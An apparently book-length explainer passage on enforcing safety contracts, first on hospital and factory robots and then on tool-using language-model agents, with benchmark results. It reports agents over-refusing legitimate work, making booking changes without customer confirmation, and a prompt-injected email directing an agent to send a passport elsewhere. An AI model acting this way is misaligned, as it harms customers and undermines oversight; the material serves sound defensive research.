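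A moving robot can also break a clause between two checks. Suppose a clause requires 0.4 m of clearance, and a round robot 0.6 m wide checks its clearance every 0.2 s while passing a nurse's elbow at 1.0 m/s. It could measure 0.402 m at two consecutive checks but come within 0.395 m halfway between them. With a check every 0.5 s, it could pass at 0.36 m without detecting the violation. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) warns of such violations in methods that enforce safety only at the moments of measurement.

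### Keeping a stop in reserve

The simplest method is to let the robot do something new only if it could still stop safely afterwards. In each control cycle, the enforcer takes the action the controller proposes and adds a *fallback manoeuvre*, which for the hospital robot means braking to a stop. It checks the whole plan against every movement the contract allows people to make. If the plan passes, the robot carries out the proposed action for one cycle; otherwise, it carries out the braking from the last plan that passed.

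Let one cycle last 0.2 s, the robot's reaction time. The separation formula from the section on people gives the gap the robot needs to hold speed v for one more cycle and then brake:

g ≥ 0.72 + v + 0.25v²

Solving for v gives the highest speed the robot may hold at a given gap:

v ≤ 2(√(g + 0.28) − 1)

At a gap of 1.0 m, the robot may move towards the person at up to 2(√1.28 − 1), or about 0.26 m/s. The limit rises to 0.67 m/s at 1.5 m and to the robot's full speed of 1.0 m/s at 1.97 m. At 0.72 m or less, the robot may not move towards the person at all.

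The next table follows the robot as a person walks straight at it and its controller keeps asking to hold speed:

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Gap needed to hold speed (m) | Gap needed to brake now (m) | Enforcer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 | 1.0 | 1.97 | 1.45 | hold speed |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | 1.0 | 1.97 | 1.45 | brake |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 1.41 | 0.97 | brake |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.57 | brake |
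| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0 | – | – | stay at rest |

At 0.2 s the new plan fails, but the plan from time 0 already contained a stop. The enforcer had checked that stop against a person walking at 1.6 m/s, so the robot has exactly enough room to complete it. In every later cycle, either a new plan passes with its own stop, or the robot follows the stop it already has. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified stop available, whatever its controller proposes.

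The enforcer can also let the robot slow down more gently when people move less. If the person stands still during the first cycle, the gap at 0.2 s is 1.77 m. The robot still can't hold 1.0 m/s, but the enforcer accepts a plan that slows it to 0.85 m/s by the end of the cycle.

This method requires a manoeuvre that always works and ends somewhere safe. A robot on wheels can usually stop, but a drone can't safely switch off its motors in mid-air. The method also rejects some safe actions, because the enforcer checks only one escape manoeuvre. If that manoeuvre is braking, the enforcer rejects any plan in which the robot couldn't brake in time to avoid a bed, even if it could turn into an empty side corridor.

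### Control barrier functions

With a fallback manoeuvre, the enforcer accepts or rejects a whole plan. A *control barrier function* lets it correct the controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) developed the method with cars in mind.

The engineer chooses a function m of the robot's state x that is zero or more in the states the robot should stay in and negative elsewhere. It measures how much room is left. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u, where u is the command to the motors. Then m is a control barrier function if, in every state, the robot has some available command u with

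∇m(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αm(x)

The left side is the rate at which m changes under the command u, and α is a positive constant. When m is large, it may fall quickly. As m approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so m never becomes negative.

At each step, the filter takes the controller's command w and finds the command u that minimises ‖u − w‖² while satisfying the inequality. This is a small *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve quickly because the inequality is linear in u.

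For the hospital robot, m can be the room left after braking:

m = g − 0.4 − 0.8v − 0.25v²

If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot accelerates at a, then m changes at the rate −(v + 1.6)(1 + a/2). Full braking, a = −2, makes this rate zero, so a moving robot always has a permitted command. Rearranging the inequality gives the filter's limit on acceleration:

a ≤ 2(αm/(v + 1.6) − 1)

Suppose the gap is 1.5 m and the robot is moving at 0.6 m/s, with its controller commanding a constant speed. Then m = 0.53 m. With α = 2 per second, the limit is −1.04 m/s², so the filter makes the robot brake at about half strength. With α = 5, the limit is +0.41 m/s², so the filter doesn't change the command. A small α slows the robot early and gently, but with α = 2 a robot at rest won't set off towards a person less than 1.2 m away.

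A large α is risky if the robot updates its commands too rarely. With α = 5, if the robot accelerates at the permitted 0.41 m/s² for a whole 0.2 s cycle and the person keeps approaching, m falls from 0.53 m to −0.01 m, and even full braking then stops the robot 1 cm too close. The fallback check covers the whole cycle, so it would have allowed at most 0.37 m/s².

Engineers can fix this by limiting the time between updates. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) derives such a limit for a robot steering around obstacles that keep a constant velocity during each step. Its barrier has two constants that play the role of α. If both equal λ, the longest safe step is about 0.62/λ, or 0.31 s for λ = 2 and 0.12 s for λ = 5. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead tightens the inequality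 to cover the whole interval between steps. This requires knowing what the person will do during the interval, which a robot doesn't know in practice.

Finding a suitable m is the hard part. The obvious choice, m = g − 0.4, ignores the braking distance. It suits textbook examples in which the controller sets an object's speed directly, but *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) points out that real machines receive forces or accelerations as commands. Even with a good m for each obstacle, the quadratic program may have no solution when the safety conditions conflict with each other or with the motors' limits. For robots with linear dynamics, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that show in advance where a solution exists. Some designers let the program violate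 the inequality at a penalty so it always returns a command, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

Derajić and colleagues train a neural network to find m. They define m as the clearance minus a quantity that the network can't make negative, so the network can never classify a state that already breaks the clause as safe. It can still be wrong about whether the robot can stay safe. The method has no proven bound on this error, so they test each trained function by simulating the robot from many starting states. They tried the method on 15 simulated systems and on a mobile robot among pedestrians.

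A filter that makes the smallest correction can also leave the robot stuck. If the controller orders the robot straight ahead and a bed blocks its path, the smallest correction may be to stop, and the robot then stays in front of the bed indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted stopping points, along with cases in which the filtered robot circles forever or drifts away without limit.

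### Computing everywhere people could be

*Reachability analysis* computes all the states a system could reach within a given time. The calculation is easy for a person in a corridor. The hospital robot needs 0.7 s to stop from full speed, and in that time someone walking at up to 1.6 m/s can reach any point in a disc of radius 1.12 m around where she started. The robot's reachable area is a narrow strip, because it follows a known plan. The plan is safe if her disc, enlarged by the 0.4 m clearance, stays off the strip until the robot stops.

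This approach handles crowds much better than the finite game, where a second person raised the number of states from billions to trillions. The program starts from the present situation and draws one more disc for each additional person.

For more complicated machines, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so the program computes a larger set that contains it. The result is still safe, but the robot sometimes stops for a collision that could never happen. The sets also grow with time, so the program looks ahead only until the robot has stopped. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes planners for robot arms that save time by computing a library of reachable sets beforehand and combining them during operation.

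*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system that combines reachable sets with a fallback manoeuvre to protect people working beside a robot arm. Cameras track markers on the person's body, and the program encloses each body part and each segment of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It checks whether any two capsules could meet before the arm brakes to a stop along its planned path. The calculation takes 0.4 ms on average.

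Stopping before every possible contact wastes a lot of time when a robot arm and people share a table. SARA shield therefore uses a weaker clause than the hospital's. The arm may touch someone while moving if its kinetic energy is below a limit for that body part and type of contact. With a blunt tool, the limit is 0.49 J for a hand and 0.11 J for a face. With an edged tool, it is 0.375 J for a hand that can move away but only 0.02 J for one trapped against the table. Because of this difference, the program also uses the reachable sets to work out whether the arm could trap someone.

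To measure the cost of safety, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to an arm that was switched off. They then simulated how much of its own work the arm would have completed under different rules:

| Rule | Work completed with a blunt tool | Provably safe under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | yes |
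| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no, sharp tools can still injure |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact | 59.2% | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | yes |

On a real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the work, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. In another test, the arm pressed tools of four shapes against a force sensor that imitates parts of the body, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

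The proof assumes that nobody moves into a harmful contact, so the arm's own speed determines how hard it hits a person. It wouldn't cover the running doctor. The energy limits would also be impractical for a heavy delivery robot. If the hospital robot weighs 60 kg and all of its kinetic energy counts, it meets the 1.6 J limit for a blunt contact with the chest only below 0.23 m/s. The limits are practical for a light arm. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used the SARA limits to check a learned controller in a factory and found a peak energy of 0.295 J in the zone where the arm slows down for people.

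Hospital visitors don't wear markers. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replace the markers with ordinary cameras and a neural network that predicts where each joint of the body will be over the next 0.4 s. They compare the network's predictions with recordings it hasn't seen, then draw a sphere around each predicted joint, large enough to have contained the real joint in 99.99% of those recordings. This method is called *conformal prediction*. The typical sphere has a volume of 0.09 m³, compared with 0.69 m³ if the program assumes that people may move at 2.0 m/s in any direction, so the arm stops less often.

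In exchange, the guarantee becomes statistical. The team replayed the network's 436 failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm, and four of them led to a dangerous contact. From this they calculate, with 99.999% confidence, fewer than 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just under the limit of one for the safety level that such robots usually need. But the figure applies only to movements like those in the test recordings, which came from one person, and to someone who is in the arm's way for 2.3 minutes an hour. The system also handles only one person at a time and has no backup if a camera fails, so it couldn't yet be certified.

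Guarantees are even rarer for long tasks that involve a lot of physical contact. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, finds that formal support for them is weak. *X-Safe* (2026), a safeguard for learned arm controllers, covers the arm's collisions with itself and with objects that hardly move, so it does not cover collisions with people.

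### Proving the rule and monitoring the model

The methods so far check one situation at a time. *Differential dynamic logic* can prove that a rule for accepting actions is safe in every situation and for any length of time. Its formulas describe programs that mix computation with physical motion. A typical one has the form

start → [(control ; motion)*] safe

Here "control" is a program that chooses an action, "motion" is a set of differential equations, and the star means any number of repetitions. The formula means that if the robot begins in an acceptable state, it is safe after every possible run. Mitsch and colleagues used this logic in their proof of passive safety.

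Fulton and Platzer apply it in *Safe AI for CPS* to a car that has to stop before a fixed obstacle. An unknown disturbance can add up to d to the car's acceleration, so the proof uses a braking strength of B − d instead of the full B. The hospital could treat its wet floor the same way. If water can reduce the robot's braking by up to 1.0 m/s², the robot needs a gap of 3.02 m at full speed instead of 1.97 m, and the proof then covers both wet and dry floors.

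No algorithm can decide all such formulas, so somebody has to guide the proof, usually by supplying an invariant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step.

The proof applies to the equations, and a real robot may not match them. A tool called ModelPlex therefore turns the proved formula into two tests that run on the robot:

- The *controller monitor* checks that the chosen action is one the proof allows. For the hospital robot, this means that the robot is braking fully or has enough room to do something else.
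- The *model monitor* checks that the world has behaved as the equations predict. If the robot brakes fully from 1.0 m/s, it should be down to 0.6 m/s after 0.2 s. On a wet floor that the model doesn't include, it is still doing 0.8 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm.

The alarm may come too late to protect the person in front of the robot, but the robot can drive more slowly for the rest of its round.

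Fulton and Platzer use both monitors to train a learning agent safely. As long as the model monitor detects no mismatch, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. When it detects one, the agent may try anything, and in a refined version it earns a reward for returning to situations the model describes. In their experiments, this reward brought the agent back quickly. A robot among patients should brake instead, as it should when it is outside a shield's safe set.

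### Proving a neural controller safe in advance

A runtime monitor treats the controller as a black box. If the controller is a small neural network, engineers can instead prove before the robot starts that the network never chooses a forbidden action. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this in four steps:

1. Prove in differential dynamic logic that a general rule for choosing actions is safe, and keep the invariant from the proof.
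2. Use ModelPlex to turn the rule into a condition on the state and the action.
3. Ask a program that analyses neural networks to look for a state inside the invariant in which the network's action violates this condition.
4. If the program proves that no such state exists, the guarantee carries over to the network, for any length of time.

For the hospital robot, the program would search for a gap g and a speed v that satisfy g ≥ 0.25v² + 0.8v + 0.4 but at which the network's chosen acceleration leaves too little room to brake one cycle later. It wouldn't need to simulate driving, because the proof in step 1 covers the motion.

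Existing tools are inadequate without that division of labour. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that one tool could analyse a drone's motion only for a limited time, while another could analyse its network but not differential equations. The condition in step 3 is also hard to check because it contains terms such as v², and most programs that analyse networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues replace the curves with straight-line approximations and split the problem into pieces. They then check each apparent violation against the original formula, since the approximation may have produced it.

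The main test used a set of neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Each network has 270 neurons and is used after a different previous piece of advice. For an intruder in level flight, the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each check took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the network advises a descent while the pilot is climbing on the system's earlier advice, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the two networks that had passed also gave unsafe advice.

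Another of their networks, which steers an airship in gusty wind, performed very well in trials but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range. The dangerous gusts were unlikely, so ordinary testing had missed them.

If engineers prove in advance that a network obeys the contract, they don't need to filter its actions, so nothing overrides the controller in the middle of a task. But they have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network, and the largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 neurons. Robot controllers that take in camera images and spoken instructions are many thousands of times larger, so a filter is the only realistic choice for them.

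The two approaches can share most of the work. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves one model of motorway driving safe and derives from it both a runtime monitor and the conditions for verifying a network. The two approaches also depend on the same sensors, so if the robot doesn't detect a patient, neither the verified network nor the filter will stop it.

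### Safety systems that work separately

An enforcer that runs on the same computer as the controller may crash along with it. Engineers of critical systems therefore often build the enforcer as a separate device with its own sensors and the power to override the controller.

Such a device needs rules for when to step in. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes SMOF, a method for generating them. Engineers first list the hazards and the available interventions, such as braking or blocking acceleration. The software then identifies *alert states*, which the robot must pass through before it can break a clause, and searches for interventions that keep it from going further.

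The method also rejects rules that would make the robot useless, such as permanently cutting the power at the first alert, and looks for temporary interventions instead. This requirement is often why it finds no solution. LAAS-CNRS has applied the method to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. The lab also tried computing the rules as a game, like the one in the previous section, but abandoned this approach because it was too slow.

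In *A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics*, Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues (2021) tested a safety controller for a factory cell where a person and a robot arm share a spot-welding job. Software generated the controller from a model of the risks in the cell. The team then built a *digital twin* of the cell, a simulation that can exchange data with the real equipment. It included the worker, the arm, a laser scanner and a light barrier, so the team could rehearse dangerous situations without putting anybody in the cell. These rehearsals can reveal mistakes in the controller, but only in situations that somebody thinks to simulate.

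*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds a separate safety system to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot's navigation software is unverified. A small safety program runs beside it with a single rule: if an obstacle is within 5 cm, stop. A third program passes the navigation commands to the wheels, but replaces them with zero speed when the safety program requests a stop.

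The team verified two parts of this design. They used a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, to show that whenever the safety program records that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. They also used a simplified model of the third program to prove that a stop request always overrides the navigation software. In simulation, the robot came too close to walls so often that they had to adjust its navigation settings. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into its path, and it stopped each time it detected one within the limit.

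These proofs don't account for timing or braking. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the model checker can't handle time, and as soon as the safety program sends the stop command, it adds the belief that the robot has stopped. The fixed 5 cm limit also ignores the robot's speed. Given the hospital robot's brakes and reaction time, reacting at 5 cm avoids a stationary obstacle only if the robot is moving at 0.2 m/s or less. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the timing needs further work and that stopping near a hazard may itself be unsafe. In their prototype, the safety program also shared a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software, although they intend to separate them.

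The hospital could use the same layout with a different rule. A small separate computer with its own laser scanner would measure the gap and the speed in every cycle, and intervene as soon as the gap fell below 0.72 + v + 0.25v². The formula is short enough for an engineer to verify the whole program, and the navigation software could then be as complex as needed.

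## Enforcing a contract on a software agent that uses tools

A language-model agent that books hotels or edits files has no momentum, which is the worst problem for a robot's enforcer. The agent's enforcer can hold a booking for ten seconds while it checks the clauses, and if it refuses the booking, usually nothing happens. But the agent's surroundings are harder to describe than the robot's. Two numbers, the gap and the speed, were enough to describe the corridor game, but the effect of a booking depends on the hotel's website, the bank's fees and what the customer meant by a vague reply.

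The same scheme applies to a software agent that uses tools. The state is a record of what has happened so far, such as which rooms the agent has booked, how much money it has committed and who has received the customer's passport. The actions are *tool calls*, which are structured requests like `book("Aurora", 1, 900)`, meaning "book the Hotel Aurora for night 1 for up to 900 euros". The environment includes the customer and every service that answers a call. The controller is the language model, and the enforcer sits between the model and the tools. The usual fallback action is to refuse the call.

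Most companies put their rules only in the instructions the model reads before it starts. Models follow such rules most of the time. But an impatient customer can get a model to break a rule, and so can instructions placed in an email or web page, an attack known as *prompt injection*. An enforcer has to uphold the contract even when the model has been tricked.

### Offering only the permitted calls

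One way to prevent a forbidden call is to leave it off the model's list of tools. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a software library that does this. The developer writes a protocol, which lists the possible states of a conversation and the steps permitted in each. For an agent that handles refunds, it could look like this:

| State | Permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the agent verifies the customer's identity | Verified, or Denied if the check fails |
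| Verified | the agent proposes a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | a person approves or rejects it | Refunded or Denied |

In the Start state, the refund tool is hidden from the model. If the model calls the tool by name anyway, the library returns an error and the tool doesn't run. This is a pre-shield, like the one that gave the robot a list of safe speeds.

The library also checks the protocol before anyone uses it. It rejects a protocol if the conversation has a state with no path to an ending. If another developer extends the refund agent with an "instant refund" that skips the approval, the library rejects the extension and lists the skipped steps.

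Sikaroudi tested the method on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The test protocol had two states, Chatting and Confirmed. The agent could look things up in both, but it could change bookings only in Confirmed, which it reached when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

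When the simulated customers cooperated, the standard agent never broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told them to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with words like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | restricted | 22 of 50 | 0 |
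| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | restricted | 105 of 128 | 0 |

Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant. In one gpt-4.1 run, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights but refused to confirm. The standard agent created a new booking that nobody had requested and failed the task. The restricted agent explained that it needed a clear yes, got one, and made the right change.

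The restricted agent's zeros follow from the design, because the library and the test used the same definition of a "yes". The standard agent's failures are more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the unconfirmed changes, and in all but two the customer had clearly not agreed. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark still gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

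The restriction also caused some failures. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the restricted agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Before the gpt-4.1 test, Sikaroudi added three sentences to the agent's instructions, telling it to explain that it needs a yes and ask again. The restricted agent then transferred fewer customers than the standard agent, though the change of model may also have contributed.

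A protocol this simple controls when the agent may change a booking, but not which change it makes. Once the customer agrees to a new seat, the agent can use any tool that changes bookings, including the one that cancels the flight, until the customer's next message. An enforcer must therefore also check the details of each call.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes such a check for the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The check compares every call that would change a booking with the airline's rules and the current database. In 24 conversations, it blocked 33 calls, including 14 cancellations of tickets that weren't eligible and 8 with the wrong amount of compensation. The rate of wrongful actions fell by 19 percentage points and the rate of completed tasks rose by 15, probably because the agent can correct its mistake after a call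 is blocked.

### Rules about the whole sequence of calls

Some clauses depend on everything the agent has done so far. Xiao and colleagues write such clauses in temporal logic, and their system, ContrAgent, turns each into an automaton that tracks the agent's calls. The formulas are built from facts a program can check without judgement: which tool the agent is calling, whether an argument matches a pattern, how many times the agent has used a tool, or whether the caller has a certain permission.

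In their example, the agent must get approval before it issues a refund, and no refund may exceed 42 dollars. Suppose a second clause requires a confirmation message after every refund. A session could then go as follows:

| Proposed step | Refund clause | Confirmation clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund 30 dollars | would fail | nothing pending | blocked |
| get approval | holds | nothing pending | runs |
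| refund 50 dollars | would fail | nothing pending | blocked |
| refund 30 dollars | holds | confirmation pending | runs |
| end the session | holds | would fail | reminder to confirm |

The 42-dollar limit applies to each refund separately, so the agent could still pay out 84 dollars in two calls. Capping the total would require a clause that limits the running sum of refunds.

When ContrAgent blocks a call, it tells the model which clause was involved and what to do first, such as checking the refund policy. The contract's author can also have it substitute a safe call or pass the decision to a person.

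The confirmation clause is a liveness property, so there is no single call that breaks it and could be blocked. ContrAgent keeps the obligation pending, reminds the agent of it when the session is about to end, and records a failure if the session closes without the message. A stricter contract could require the confirmation to be the agent's next action. The enforcer would then reject every other call, but it still couldn't make the model send the message.

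Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which gives agents written procedures for seven services, such as a bank and a library. Some tasks are ones the procedure permits and others are ones it forbids. They compared four arrangements with the same model:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
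| Second language model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The two safeguards that relied on a model's judgement made the agent refuse a lot of legitimate work, especially when procedures were long. When a task had ten or more rules, the agent with written instructions completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent stayed at 77% or above. With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

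Sequence rules can also stop some prompt injections. ContrAgent refuses to send anything to an email address that came from a tool's output if the user never mentioned the address and the task doesn't need it. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, this rule cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

These clauses can only cover what the monitor can observe. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues encoded 37 rules that depend only on the names, arguments and order of the calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database, such as whether a ticket is refundable. Enforcing those rules requires a record of the relevant facts as well as the calls.

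### A proof with every call

Proof-Carrying Contracts, the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues in which every tool call needs a proof, include such a record. In their travel example, where a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip, the record contains the money committed, the people who have received the passport, the bookings and the hotel ratings. In symbols, the three clauses are

spent ≤ 2000 ∧ disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

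No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so both parties agree at the start on a language model and a prompt for rating hotels out of 10 from photos and reviews. They treat the model's recorded answer as the truth.

The trusted program that checks the proofs is called the Airlock. Each tool comes with a description of every state that could arise while a call is running, including half-finished and failed attempts. From this description, the contract and the information the agent can see, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove:

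If a state fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, every state that could arise from it during the call also satisfies them.

The agent must also prove that the tool's description covers the call. Otherwise the description might list no states for an unusual request, and the statement would be vacuously true.

Suppose the agency's agent has not booked anything yet. It favors the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Hotel Aurora already has a rating of 8.

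| Clause | Book the Aurora for 900 euros | Book the Belvedere for 260 euros |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2,000 euros committed | at most 900 | at most 260 |
| Passport only to the consulate | nothing sent | nothing sent |
| Every booked hotel rated at least 7 | rated 8 | no rating recorded |
| Airlock's decision | accepted | rejected |

The agent can prove that the Aurora booking satisfies all three clauses. The Belvedere booking violates at least one, so no correct proof exists for it. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the recorded 5. Later, an injected email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects that call because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or recognise the email as an attack.

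But the clauses don't guarantee a good plan. If the agent books the Aurora for a second night at the same price, it has 200 euros left for the third. Both bookings comply with the contract, but if no hotel with a rating of 7 or more costs 200 euros or less, the agent can't finish the job. The contract then expires after 30 days, and the family gets back the 300 euros it had set aside as payment.

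#### Why checking is easier than deciding

A company could instead write an authorisation policy, a list of rules that sets in advance which calls may run. Its author has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. A limit of 600 euros per night would keep three nights within the budget, but it would also forbid a trip whose nights cost 900, 500 and 500 euros. Under Proof-Carrying Contracts, the family states only what must remain true, and the agent has to justify each call in its current situation.

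Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The untrusted agent searches for the proof, perhaps with help from an automated prover, and the Airlock only verifies each step, so a bad proof wastes the agent's time but can't cause a breach.

This advantage is small for the travel contract, because an ordinary program could add up the prices and look up the ratings without any proofs. Proofs become useful when a clause is hard to decide. Suppose the family also wants to be sure that it can always afford to get home. A program might have to search thousands of connections to decide this, but the agent can prove it by presenting one affordable route, and the Airlock adds up the fares.

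#### When the world changes during the proof

Writing a proof takes time, and meanwhile prices change and messages arrive. The Airlock therefore runs its own control routine between calls. The agent must state how many runs of this routine its proof allows for, and prove that its call will be safe after any change that could happen during those runs. If the proof arrives too late, the Airlock doesn't run the call.

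The control routine also handles clauses that an agent would break by doing nothing, such as one that requires the contract to close within 30 days. As the deadline approaches, the routine ends the contract and refunds the payment, which serves the same purpose as braking does for the robot.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold at every instant for any agent, even a malicious one, as long as the tools' descriptions and the recorded facts match the world. They have not yet tested how often agents find the proofs they need in time, or what this costs. Language models in 2026 write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so the simple arithmetic of a travel budget should rarely delay them.

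### Proving the rules in advance

The designs so far require tools whose effects someone can describe. A programming agent often has a tool that runs any command the agent writes, and the text of a command may reveal little about what the command does. For example, a script called "run_tests" could send a password file to a stranger.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. The system records which files the command reads and writes, and holds outgoing messages until it has checked them. It translates these events into 11 basic actions, such as read, copy and upload, and compares them with a policy. If the policy allows all the actions, the system applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

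The policy depends on labels that move with the data. In their example, an agent may read a company's list of servers but may not send it outside:

1. The agent uploads a status report to a website. The report has the label Public, so the system allows this.
2. The agent copies the list of servers into the report. This is allowed too, but the report's label changes to Sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the command from step 1, word for word. The system blocks it.

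The policy in Sistla and colleagues' tests has 24 rules, enough that mistakes could go unnoticed, so they proved seven properties of it for action sequences of any length. One is that data labeled Secret never reaches the model. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. A language model wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them. Because the proofs are about the policy, the agent doesn't have to supply any while it works.

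In recorded runs from two benchmarks for programming agents, the system blocked all 344 attacks that used channels it could trace. It also stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A language model that reviewed the same commands caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the model also had the policy's text, it stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught only 89.2% of the attacks.

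These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. Many of the false alarms come from the system's caution. For example, if a command searches every file on the computer for a word, the system assumes the model has read the secret files and blocks what the model does next.

A verifier can also prove properties of the agent itself, if the agent is an ordinary program that calls a language model at certain points. In *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes such programs. Each model call inside the program has its own small contract. A checker tests the model's answer and requests another if it fails. If no answer passes, the program uses a fallback known to satisfy the contract. A verifier then proves that the whole program satisfies its hard constraints for every input,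 whatever the models inside it produce.

Engineers can later train those models to do the task better, and the proof remains valid because it doesn't depend on the models' answers. Neural controllers for robots, by contrast, need a new proof after every round of training.

The agents broke no constraints in any of the tests. In one test, an agent had to add the annotations that a verifier needs to prove a program correct, under a hard constraint that it could not cheat by changing the program. It succeeded on 97.0% of the problems, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed 52.6%, more than another constrained agent that used the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Qwen3-8B agent still failed nearly half the tasks, even though it broke no rules. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that satisfy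 the constraints are useless for the task, so they train for performance separately.

### Clauses that may be broken and repaired

Some requirements are too vague or too minor to justify blocking the agent. A bank may want its assistant to sound professional, but one careless sentence does little damage if the next is better. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore divides a contract into hard and soft clauses. A single violation of a hard clause, such as "reveal no personal data", is a breach. The agent may break a soft clause if it recovers within a set number of steps.

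The definition of compliance has three parameters. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if both of these hold:

- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard clause throughout the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft clauses it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose a contract has ten soft clauses, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may break one of them indefinitely. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to repair at least one.

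Repairing violations makes a large difference in long sessions. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it gets through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time. If it can repair 95% of its violations, it finishes those 100 steps with no unrepaired violations at least 95% of the time.

This calculation doesn't help with hard clauses, because apologizing for a leak doesn't make the data private again. For those clauses, the guarantee depends entirely on p. With p = 0.99, a bank that handles 10,000 sessions a day could have about 100 breaches a day and still satisfy the definition. An enforcer that blocks every forbidden call gives a much stronger guarantee.

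Bhardwaj tested the method on seven models from six companies in 1,980 sessions, using a contract for a financial adviser. In the main comparison of 420 sessions, half the agents had the contract in their instructions and a monitor that checked their answers, and the other half had neither. Another language model judged whether each answer followed the contract's clauses.

The evaluation mainly measured detection. The monitor recorded hard violations but didn't prevent or repair them. On average, agents with the contract complied with 97.3% of the hard clauses and agents without it complied with 96.1%. The difference wasn't statistically significant for five of the seven models. One model, Mistral Large 3, averaged more than four hard violations per six-turn session even with the contract.

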